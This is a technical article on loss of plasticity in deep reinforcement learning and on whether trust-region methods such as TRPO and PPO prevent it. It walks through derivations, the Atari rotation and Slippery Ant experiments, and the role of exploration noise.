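# Loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning and the trust-region methods meant to prevent it

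## What plasticity and trust regions are

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the behaviour, and training makes many small changes to the network's weights. Networks trained this way can gradually lose the ability to learn. Researchers call this ability "plasticity", a term borrowed from neuroscience, and its decline "loss of plasticity".

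A trust region limits how far one update can move the program's behaviour from what it was before the update. The two best-known methods built on this idea are Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017). Both are older than most of the work on plasticity, and they were designed to prevent a different problem, a single oversized update that ruins a good policy. The question of whether limiting each update can also protect the ability to learn came later.

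### Agents, returns and advantages

At each time step $t$, the learner, called the agent, observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated ant-like robot as an agent. Its actions are the torques at eight joints, and its reward depends on the distance covered and the size of the action. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the ant jumps too high.

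The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. Most formulations multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent is trained to maximise the expected return $J(\pi)$.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation is under a given policy. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$ from there. The action-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

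$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

If a state is worth 10 on average and a particular action there leads to 12, that action has an advantage of +2, and training should make it more likely. An action with a negative advantage should become less likely.

An actor-critic agent trains two networks, or two branches of one network. The actor represents the policy and the critic estimates the value function. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) describes the on-policy version, in which the agent runs its current policy to collect a batch of experience, called a rollout. The critic then learns to predict the returns, and the actor shifts probability towards actions with positive estimated advantage. The simplest advantage estimate is the return that followed the action minus the critic's prediction for the state. A critic can also learn before an episode ends by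 using the target $R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, which is the next reward $R_{t+1}$ plus the critic's own discounted estimate $\hat V$ for the next state. This is temporal-difference learning, and using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

Algorithms differ in how long they keep their data. PPO is on-policy. It collects a batch with the current policy, makes several passes (epochs) over it, and then collects a new one. Off-policy algorithms store experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it long after the policy that produced it has changed. Two that recur in the literature on plasticity are the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns action-values and became known for playing Atari games, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which is common in simulated robotics. Their replay ratio is the number of gradient steps per environment step. The survey *Plasticity Loss in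 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 0.25 for the original DQN and 1 for SAC. The number of epochs is a rough equivalent in PPO, since more epochs mean more optimisation on the same experience.

### Why the data and the targets keep moving

In reinforcement learning, the inputs and targets change during training even when the task is fixed, unlike the images and labels in ordinary supervised learning. As the ant learns to walk, it reaches postures it never reached while it was falling over, so the inputs to both networks shift. The critic's targets also shift, because they are the returns of a policy that keeps improving.

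*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that bootstrapping also makes the training target move. A temporal-difference target depends on the network's own parameters (usually a slightly outdated copy), so it changes as the network learns, even if the policy and inputs stay fixed. PPO's actor also has a moving objective, because the objective compares each update with the policy that collected the latest batch, and that policy changes from batch to batch.

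A changing task adds change from outside the agent. Dohare and colleagues altered the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, and the agent had to relearn its gait each time to walk as fast as possible. Some Atari games fall in between, because their rules are fixed but the agent's own progress changes what it encounters. Certain games show new scenes as the player advances, and in Seaquest the rewards grow.

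Researchers have not settled which kind of change does the most harm. Klein and colleagues note that units fall dormant even in agents that learn from a fixed dataset, which suggests that moving targets are the main problem. They contrast this with other researchers' view that new targets require, in theory, only a new output layer, whereas new inputs can force a network to rebuild its features (the outputs of its last hidden layer). The pace of change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that the abrupt task switches assumed in existing studies are unrealistic, and finds that smoothing the transition can reduce the loss of plasticity.

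### What counts as loss of plasticity

An informal test is to ask whether the trained network learns something new as well as a freshly initialised one would. Lyle and colleagues turned this into a formula. Take the weights $\theta_t$ at some point in training, draw a new learning problem with loss function $\ell$ from a broad family $\mathcal{L}$, run a chosen optimiser for a set number of steps, and call the resulting weights $\theta_t^*$. Then

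$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{L}}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right],$$

where $b$ is the loss of some trivial baseline, for example a constant prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the problems drawn. The lower the final loss, the higher the plasticity. The network has lost plasticity to the extent that $P(\theta_t)$ has fallen below $P(\theta_0)$, its value at initialisation, and in this comparison $b$ cancels.

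Klein and colleagues proposed a definition that covers most earlier ones. It takes a network's loss after training on the last of a sequence of tasks and subtracts the loss that a randomly initialised network reaches on that last task with the same optimiser. A positive difference means the network has lost plasticity. More recently, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, defined plasticity as the fraction of the initial loss on a probing task that a network can remove within a given number of steps. They build the task by adding random offsets to the network's current predictions, which keeps the starting loss roughly constant throughout training.

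All of these definitions concern what an optimiser can achieve from the current weights, not what the architecture can represent. A network with a billion parameters may be able to represent an enormous range of functions, but if all its units are saturated (stuck where their output no longer responds to the input), gradient descent cannot reach any of them. A network that can still learn, but needs far more steps than a fresh one, has also lost plasticity under a fixed training budget. The optimiser's running averages can contribute to the loss, and *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests including them in the definition. It also points out that the loss can be temporary, because a network may enter a region where optimisation is slow and later leave it.

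Researchers also use "plasticity" to mean the ability to generalise, that is, to do well on unseen data after training on new data. A network may fit its new training set perfectly and still do worse on the test set than a freshly initialised one. The formulas above mostly capture the ability to train, which suits reinforcement learning because it often has no clean division between training and test data.

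Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones because the new gradient updates overwrite the representations the old tasks relied on. In principle, a network could retain every old skill and be unable to acquire another. Remedies for one problem can worsen the other. Resetting weights restores the ability to learn, but a reset that goes too far erases what the network had learned. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) nevertheless connects the two, arguing that the features of a continually trained network collapse into a low-dimensional subspace, after which the network forgets old knowledge and learns new knowledge slowly.

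A plateau in a learning curve is, on its own, weak evidence of plasticity loss, because ordinary convergence and poor exploration can also flatten the curve. An agent whose policy is already close to the best possible stops improving because there is little left to gain, though its network may still be able to fit something new. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found an example of poor exploration in the Atari game Assault, where the score stalled at around 2,800. At that point the game enters a new phase that requires a previously irrelevant action, and extra plasticity made no difference.

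Primacy bias is harder to separate from loss of plasticity, because it was first proposed to explain the same failures. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the term for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They let a SAC agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, it had still not recovered. In a second experiment, they gave a failing agent's replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, which learned quickly, so the stored data had been good enough to learn from.

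Primacy bias is one proposed cause of loss of plasticity, which may have several. Support for it has weakened. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the priming experiment to look for the root of the failure. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp's summary, the paper traced it to value estimates that diverge early because the first samples cover so few of the possible actions. Klein and colleagues likewise say that research has moved from early overfitting towards measurable properties of the network, such as inactive units and growing weights.

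### Why old data support only a small step

Trust regions start from a practical problem. The agent has a batch of data from its old policy $\pi$ and wants a better policy $\pi'$. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, begin with an exact identity:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the (discounted) frequency with which the new policy visits state $s$. We can estimate the advantages $A_\pi$ from the old data, but not $\rho_{\pi'}$, because we don't know which states the new policy will visit until we run it. Replacing $\rho_{\pi'}$ with the old policy's visiting frequencies $\rho_\pi$ gives a surrogate objective $L_\pi(\pi')$.

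At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope. A small enough step that raises one therefore raises the other, but we can't tell from this how small the step must be. The two diverge further from the old policy, as when a riskier gait puts the ant in postures for which the batch has no data.

To say how far is too far one needs a distance between policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at a state $s$ is

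$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')[s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between the old and new policies is zero when they assign the same probabilities to actions, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart. If the old policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new one picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.020. If the new probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, it is about 0.010.

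Schulman and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the true return,

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')[s], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

with $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage anywhere. One of their two proofs has an intuitive core. Run both policies on the same random numbers, so that they pick the same action except with some small probability $\alpha$. The surrogate already accounts for the first time they disagree. Its error comes only from cases with two or more disagreements, so it shrinks with $\alpha^2$, and the KL divergence bounds $\alpha^2$. Since the two sides of the inequality are equal at $\pi' = \pi$, any change that raises the right-hand side must improve the policy.

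The guarantee is too conservative to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, and a penalty that large permits only tiny steps.

### TRPO and the Fisher matrix

TRPO therefore drops the penalty and sets a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,\hat A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)[s_t]\right] \le \delta.$$

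Here $\theta$ is the policy network's weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights used to collect the batch, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the time steps in the batch, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action taken at step $t$. A policy with weights $\theta$ gives that action the probability $p_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The fraction is the probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. It reweights the data because the old policy chose the actions and the new one would choose them with different frequencies. The limit $\delta$ was 0.01 in all the original experiments, which in the two-action example allows a probability to move from 0.5 to about 0.57. The policies that satisfy such a constraint form the trust region in the strict sense. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the term this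 way, but with the two policies swapped in the KL divergence, which makes no difference for small steps.

The theorem's bound requires the largest divergence over all states and exact advantages, but TRPO limits the average divergence and estimates the advantages. TRPO therefore usually improves the policy at each step, but there is no proof that it always will.

To solve the problem, TRPO approximates both parts near $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Write $d = \theta - \theta_{\text{old}}$ for the step. The objective becomes linear, $g^\top d$, where $g$ is its gradient. The KL divergence needs one more term, because it is zero at $d = 0$ and cannot go below zero, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that survives is the second-order one:

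$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and its entry $F_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the average KL divergence with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. $F$ measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when the weights change in each direction.

Maximising $g^\top d$ under the limit $\frac{1}{2} d^\top F d \le \delta$ gives the direction $F^{-1} g$, the natural gradient. Stretching the step until it just fills the limit fixes its length:

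$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix gives the direction of the ordinary gradient, which treats all weights alike. The natural gradient takes longer steps where changing the weights affects behaviour less.

Forming $F$ explicitly is impractical for any sizeable network. The policy that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari had only 33,500 parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but its Fisher matrix would have more than a billion entries. They instead used the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors and gave good results after ten iterations. Because both approximations can be wrong far from the current policy, TRPO then computes the actual surrogate and KL divergence, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without this check, occasional large steps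 caused a catastrophic fall in performance. In their tests, TRPO found hopping and walking gaits that moved forward, while the older natural-gradient method, which uses the same direction with a fixed step-size coefficient, found neither.

### PPO and the clipped ratio

TRPO is awkward to implement, and it does not combine well with dropout (random noise in the network) or with an actor and critic that share parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar stability from plain gradient steps. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the probability ratio from TRPO's objective, equal to 1 when the new policy matches the old. PPO maximises

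$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[\min\!\left(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. The clip range $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic, because changes in the ratio beyond this range count only when they make the objective worse.

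Suppose the old policy took some action with probability 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.20 to 0.30. The table shows this sample with an estimated advantage of +2 and of −2.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | raises the probability |
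| −2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | lowers the probability |

Raising a good action's probability above 0.30 or lowering a bad action's below 0.20 therefore doesn't increase the objective for this sample any further. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back, however far it has gone.

In each round PPO collects a batch, computes the advantages, takes small gradient steps on the clipped objective for several epochs, and then adopts the new weights as $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1. Its purpose is to make the later steps on the same batch safe. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged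 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

Clipping is looser than TRPO's constraint because it removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses.

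### Small steps and a lasting loss

Moalla and colleagues and Dohare and colleagues both saw PPO agents collapse, even on tasks that never changed, although there is reason to expect trust regions to help preserve plasticity. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a bound on the change in the policy also bounds the change in the states it visits. Smaller updates should therefore make the data shift more slowly, and shifting data are the main suspected cause of plasticity loss. Moalla and colleagues start from a similar intuition, that PPO's trust region should prevent a rapid decline of the policy.

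The limit applies to one update at a time and is measured from the policy that the previous update produced, so neither objective restricts how far the policy moves over the whole of training. An agent that trains for 50 million steps in batches of 2,000 makes 25,000 of these updates.

The limit also applies to the policy's outputs, while plasticity depends on the weights that produce them. For example, rectified linear units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through. If we multiply the weights and biases going into a layer of these units by ten and divide the weights coming out of it by ten, every output of the network stays the same. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is then exactly zero, so a trust region on the policy does not restrict the change. But the gradients on the incoming weights are now a tenth of what they were and those on the outgoing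 weights are ten times as large, so the two networks will learn differently from then on.

Neither observation shows that real agents fail this way. A long series of small updates often leaves a network able to learn. Why can an agent still lose that ability when each update is small?

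## Testing whether an agent has lost plasticity

An agent's return can fall even if it has not lost the ability to learn. The tasks may have become harder, the agent may have forgotten a skill that it could easily relearn, it may have stopped exploring, or the run may have been unlucky. The standard test for lost plasticity compares the old agent with a fresh one on the same task, and most of the test's details are meant to rule out one of these other explanations.

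### The comparison with a fresh agent

The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a sequence of tasks and train one agent on all of them, without resetting anything in between.
2. Bring some of the tasks back later in the sequence.
3. On each task, also train a newly initialised agent, with the same settings and for the same number of steps.
4. Repeat all of this with many random seeds and compare the whole learning curves.
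5. Score the resulting policies twice, with their exploration noise on and with it off.

The best-known experiments each leave out at least one of these.

Repeating tasks is the simplest way to hold difficulty constant. If an agent scores 4,000 on its first visit to a task and only 2,500 on its third, a change in difficulty cannot explain the drop. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) does this with a single PPO agent that cycles through four simulated walking robots. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, repeats the same task many times and computes plasticity scores from the reward curves. One score is a ratio of final performances, and a ratio below 1 means that the agent's plateau has dropped.

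An agent that returns to a task after a long absence often starts with a low score again, which is a sign of forgetting. How fast the score then rises, and how high it gets before the task changes, is evidence about plasticity. A score averaged over the whole visit mixes the effects of forgetting and loss of plasticity.

If the tasks never repeat, or become harder by design, we need to compare the agent with a fresh learner. Dohare and colleagues had this problem with CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. They gave a network five classes to learn, then ten, and so on up to 100, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had kept all its plasticity. So they retrained a second network from scratch at every stage. For up to 40 classes the continuing network was ahead of the retrained one, because its earlier learning helped. By 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained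 network's, a loss that a shorter experiment would have missed.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same comparison for PPO. Their main environment was a small grid in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. The agent trained on 100 layouts in each of ten rounds, and between rounds they shuffled the input pixels, replaced the layouts with new ones, or added new layouts to the old. One agent kept its weights throughout, and another had all its weights reset before every round. The continuing agent fell behind the reset one when the pixels were shuffled or the layouts replaced. The result for replaced layouts is more surprising because the new layouts came from the same distribution as the old, so prior training should have helped. When layouts accumulated, prior training helped somewhat on the training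 layouts, but the continuing agent did worse than the reset one on layouts it had not seen.

Tests need many seeds because reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run. Dohare and colleagues used 100 runs for their main robot experiment, while MEAL's repeated-task curves come from five. Researchers have not agreed on how many seeds to use, or on most other details of testing. *Plasticine* (2025) is an open-source test framework, with more than 13 remedies and six metrics, built to address the lack of common benchmarks and evaluation protocols.

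Even a clear gap between the old agent and the fresh one does not show what went wrong. A full reset gives an agent new weights, but it also clears the optimiser's running averages and restores a policy that acts almost at random. The old agent may have lacked any of these. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to learn is confounded with its ability to generate informative data. An agent with a healthy network will fail on a new task if it keeps repeating the movements that suited the last one. It is therefore useful to record how much a policy explores and to test it with the noise off.

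Value estimates can also go wrong independently of plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with noise added to the observations or the actions, tracking the largest Q-values and probing plasticity directly. In the hardest noisy settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps still improved learning on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with the observation noise. Because a reset discards both bad value estimates and weights that have lost plasticity, an improvement after a reset is weak evidence about which one was the problem.

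### Atari games in rotation

Later tests in reinforcement learning followed the design of an experiment on Atari games. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, on a fixed rotation of games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and then switched to the next, keeping its weights and replay buffer. In a rotation of ten games, it played 180 million frames of other games before returning to the same one. The buffer held only 1 million frames, so by then it contained nothing from the earlier visit. Some of the experiments took 50 days and 2 billion interactions with the environment.

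In a rotation of five games, Rainbow played fairly well on its first visit to each. On most games, it then learned more slowly on each return and usually finished with a lower score, until it no longer improved at all. The decline also appeared with ten games, with DQN in place of Rainbow, and with visits of 10 million or 50 million frames, though it was milder with the shorter visits.

For the fresh-agent baseline, Abbas and colleagues recorded a newly initialised Rainbow agent's learning curve on its first visit to each game and reused it for every later visit, instead of training a new agent each time. This is reasonable on average, because the games do not change and a reset agent would carry nothing over, but it hides the variation that real restarts would show. Each curve averages only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues describe their results as showing that such failures can happen,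 not that they always do.

Agents do not always lose plasticity when their task changes. Abbas and colleagues also rotated Rainbow through different modes of a single game, a milder change. In Breakout it lost plasticity, most clearly in modes that gave the player new powers such as catching or steering the ball. In Freeway it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders it kept up its performance in all modes but one. The similarity of the tasks seems to matter, though Abbas and colleagues could not predict which changes would do harm.

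Abbas and colleagues then examined the network as it played Alien in the rotation. By the tenth visit, the weights changed only 20% as much as they had on the first. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. The rotating agent's training loss was large and growing, so it still had more to learn. But its gradients had almost vanished, and fewer than 1% of the units in some layers still produced a non-zero output. They replaced the rectified linear units with concatenated ones, which pass on both the positive part of a signal and the positive part of its negation, so one of the two is almost always active. With that change, Rainbow matched or exceeded the idealised fresh agent in all five games. The new units gave no such advantage when each agent learned a single game from scratch, so the gain did not come from a generally better network.

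The modified agent still had to relearn every game at each visit. It had kept its plasticity and forgotten everything else.

### ImageNet pairs and the Slippery Ant

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their *Nature* article, begins with supervised learning because the learner there has no influence on its data. The experiment turned the ImageNet photo collection into a long sequence of small tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, a convolutional network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. Random pairs are equally hard on average early and late in the sequence, so a decline in accuracy suggests that the network has become worse at learning.

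Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. (The *Nature* version gives the early figure as up to 88%.) By then, the network performed about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, and one of them independently reproduced the results to guard against a bug. The learning rate affected how soon the decline began, but every rate they tried led to poor performance by the end.

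L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented the decline and let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, which reinitialises a few of the least-used units during training, did better. On the 5,000th task, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy in ten epochs, while a fully reinitialised network needed about 125. Their final accuracies differed only slightly, so comparing only final accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

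For reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues used the task now known as Slippery Ant, in which the friction under a simulated ant changes every 2 million steps. They drew each new friction value from 0.02 to 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so the floor could be almost as slippery as ice or grip firmly. The agent received no signal that the friction had changed. They tested four versions of PPO, with 100 runs each. The policy and the value function had separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

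| Agent | Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ | L2 penalty | Outcome as the friction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.9 and 0.999 | none | Good until the first change, then worse and worse |
| Tuned Adam | 0.99 and 0.99 | none | Much better, but a marked decline after the first two changes |
| Tuned Adam with L2 | 0.99 and 0.99 | $10^{-3}$ | Largely kept its ability to adapt |
| Tuned Adam with L2 and continual backpropagation | 0.99 and 0.99 | $10^{-4}$ | Little or no loss |

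PPO normally uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly those two averages change. With the usual values, the denominator lags far behind the numerator, so a sudden large gradient produces a very large step. Setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal removes most of the lag. Dohare and colleagues found that the largest weight change in any update was consistently much bigger with the usual values than with equal ones.

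Plain PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Over 30 runs, its average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units were dormant by the end. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent forgetting a good gait and then being unable to relearn one. Earlier studies mostly missed the problem because experiments like this usually stop at around 3 million steps.

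Only a strong L2 penalty prevented the decline, and it left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy. Dohare and colleagues explain that the penalty kept the weights very small, which stopped the agent from committing to good behaviour. Adding continual backpropagation made it possible to use a penalty ten times weaker, and with constant friction that agent kept improving until the end of the 50 million steps. Results were similar for two other simulated robots over as many as 100 million steps, except that L2 alone did not fully prevent the decline in one of them.

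The Slippery Ant experiment compares the four agents with one another and with their own early performance, but not with a fresh agent at each new friction. Dohare and colleagues rightly regard full resets as an impractical remedy for PPO, which keeps too little old data to recover from one. But a fresh agent used as a control would have shown how well PPO can do in 2 million steps at each friction.

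### Exploration noise in the Slippery Ant

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) explains the Slippery Ant results differently. For continuous actions such as joint torques, PPO usually has a Gaussian policy. A network with weights $\phi$ outputs a mean action $\mu_\phi(s)$ for state $s$, and the agent explores by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adjusts $\sigma$ along with the weights and tends to shrink it. Researchers already knew that $\sigma$ can shrink too early.

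A small $\sigma$ makes PPO's objective much steeper. The gradient of the log-probability of an action is

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, J(s)^\top \xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{a - \mu_\phi(s)}{\sigma},$$

where $J(s)$ holds the derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights. While the policy is still close to the one that collected the data, $\xi$ is ordinary random noise of size about 1, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The gradient therefore grows as $1/\sigma$. If the policy is narrow, even a slight shift of its mean makes the actions in the batch far more or far less likely.

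Grieco and colleagues extended this to PPO's clipped objective. For the average gradient $\bar g$ over a batch, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g\| \;\ge\; c\, \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2}\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_s \|J(s)\|_F^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the noise level during data collection and $\|J\|_F$ is the root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Since $\sigma$ changes little within one update, the right-hand side grows roughly as $1/\sigma$, as long as $c$ and $J$ do not shrink at the same time. The factor $c$ depends on the batch size, on how strongly the clipped objective responds to changes in log-probability, and on how heavy the tails of the gradient distribution are. It could shrink if, for example, clipping silenced most of the samples.

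A similar argument shows that the sharpness, the largest curvature of the objective in any direction, grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the sharpness. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows about tenfold and the sharpness about a hundredfold, so the largest safe learning rate falls by a factor of about 100. Adam compensates for larger gradients by rescaling them, but that does not remove the curvature.

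A third result caps the approximate rank of the curvature matrix at the number of action dimensions times the batch size as $\sigma$ approaches zero. This cap can be too high to be useful. For the robot arm that Grieco and colleagues used in their checks, it is about 172,000, but the policy network has fewer than 7,000 weights.

To check the growth rates, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach target positions and reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Over 30 seeds, the gradient norm grew on average as $\sigma$ to the power −1.24 and the sharpness as $\sigma$ to the power −2.20, in line with the predicted minimum rates of 1 and 2. Because the resets left the weights unchanged, these results are good evidence that $\sigma$ causes the growth. But $\sigma$ seems not to be the only cause, because the fitted sharpness at the same noise level, $\sigma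 = 1$, rose about ninefold, from 2.8 in the first cycle to 25.4 in the tenth. Grieco and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain this rise.

As the noise shrinks, a fixed KL limit also allows smaller changes in the mean action. For two Gaussian policies with the same $\sigma$, the KL divergence is $\|\Delta\mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between their mean actions. A limit of 0.01 lets the mean action move by 0.14 when $\sigma$ is 1, but by only 0.014 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. PPO's clipping likewise takes effect after a smaller movement. An agent that starts a new task with little noise therefore explores less, and its behaviour can change less per update even though the size of the trust region is the same.

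### The Slippery Ant again, with sigma recorded

Grieco and colleagues reran the four Slippery Ant agents with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$, averaged over the ant's eight joints. They reproduced the earlier ranking and found that $\sigma$ collapsed along with the reward in plain PPO. $\sigma$ shrank less in the two agents whose reward did not collapse, which used L2 alone and L2 plus continual backpropagation. The L2 penalty could plausibly cause this, because PPO programs commonly store the logarithm of $\sigma$ as a trainable parameter, and an L2 penalty on all parameters pulls that logarithm towards zero and therefore $\sigma$ towards 1.

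That is still a correlation, so they ran an experiment to separate $\sigma$ from the weights. They made $\sigma$ in plain PPO, which had neither remedy, follow the same path as in the agent with tuned Adam and L2. The two agents' reward curves became comparable, and their final policies scored the same with exploration noise off. On this task, then, plain PPO can adapt about as well without an L2 penalty as with one, provided its exploration noise stays high.

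A second run tested whether sharpness causes the collapse. Grieco and colleagues let $\sigma$ shrink as it does in plain PPO, but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ to match the growing curvature. The performance collapse disappeared, but the agent did not regain its ability to adapt. It levelled off slightly above 2,000, while the other methods reached about 4,000. A remedy for performance collapse may therefore not restore the ability to adapt. It is less clear why this agent failed to adapt. It had little exploration noise, but once $\sigma$ had fallen to 0.1, its learning rate was also 100 times smaller than at the start, and either could have held it back.

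The ranking of the remedies changed with whether the agents were evaluated with exploration noise. Dohare and colleagues left the noise on and found continual backpropagation ahead of L2 alone. Grieco and colleagues turned it off and found the average reward of continual backpropagation about 20% lower than that of L2 or of plain PPO with the matched $\sigma$. The noise must have lowered the L2 agent's reward more. A rough calculation shows that this loss can be large. The ant's reward at each step subtracts half the sum of the squared torques, so noise on eight joints lowers the reward by about $4\sigma^2$ per step if the penalty applies to the actions as sampled. At $\sigma = 0.5$ that is 1,000 points over a full episode, not counting any reward lost to stumbling.

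The two sets of experiments differ in some details. Grieco and colleagues waited 1,000 updates before a new unit could be replaced, while Dohare and colleagues waited 10,000. This probably matters little, because Dohare and colleagues found their method insensitive to this number. For tuned Adam, Grieco and colleagues give both $\beta$ values as 0.99 in their main text but 0.9 in their appendix. The 20% deficit would be better supported if someone reproduced it with all the original settings.

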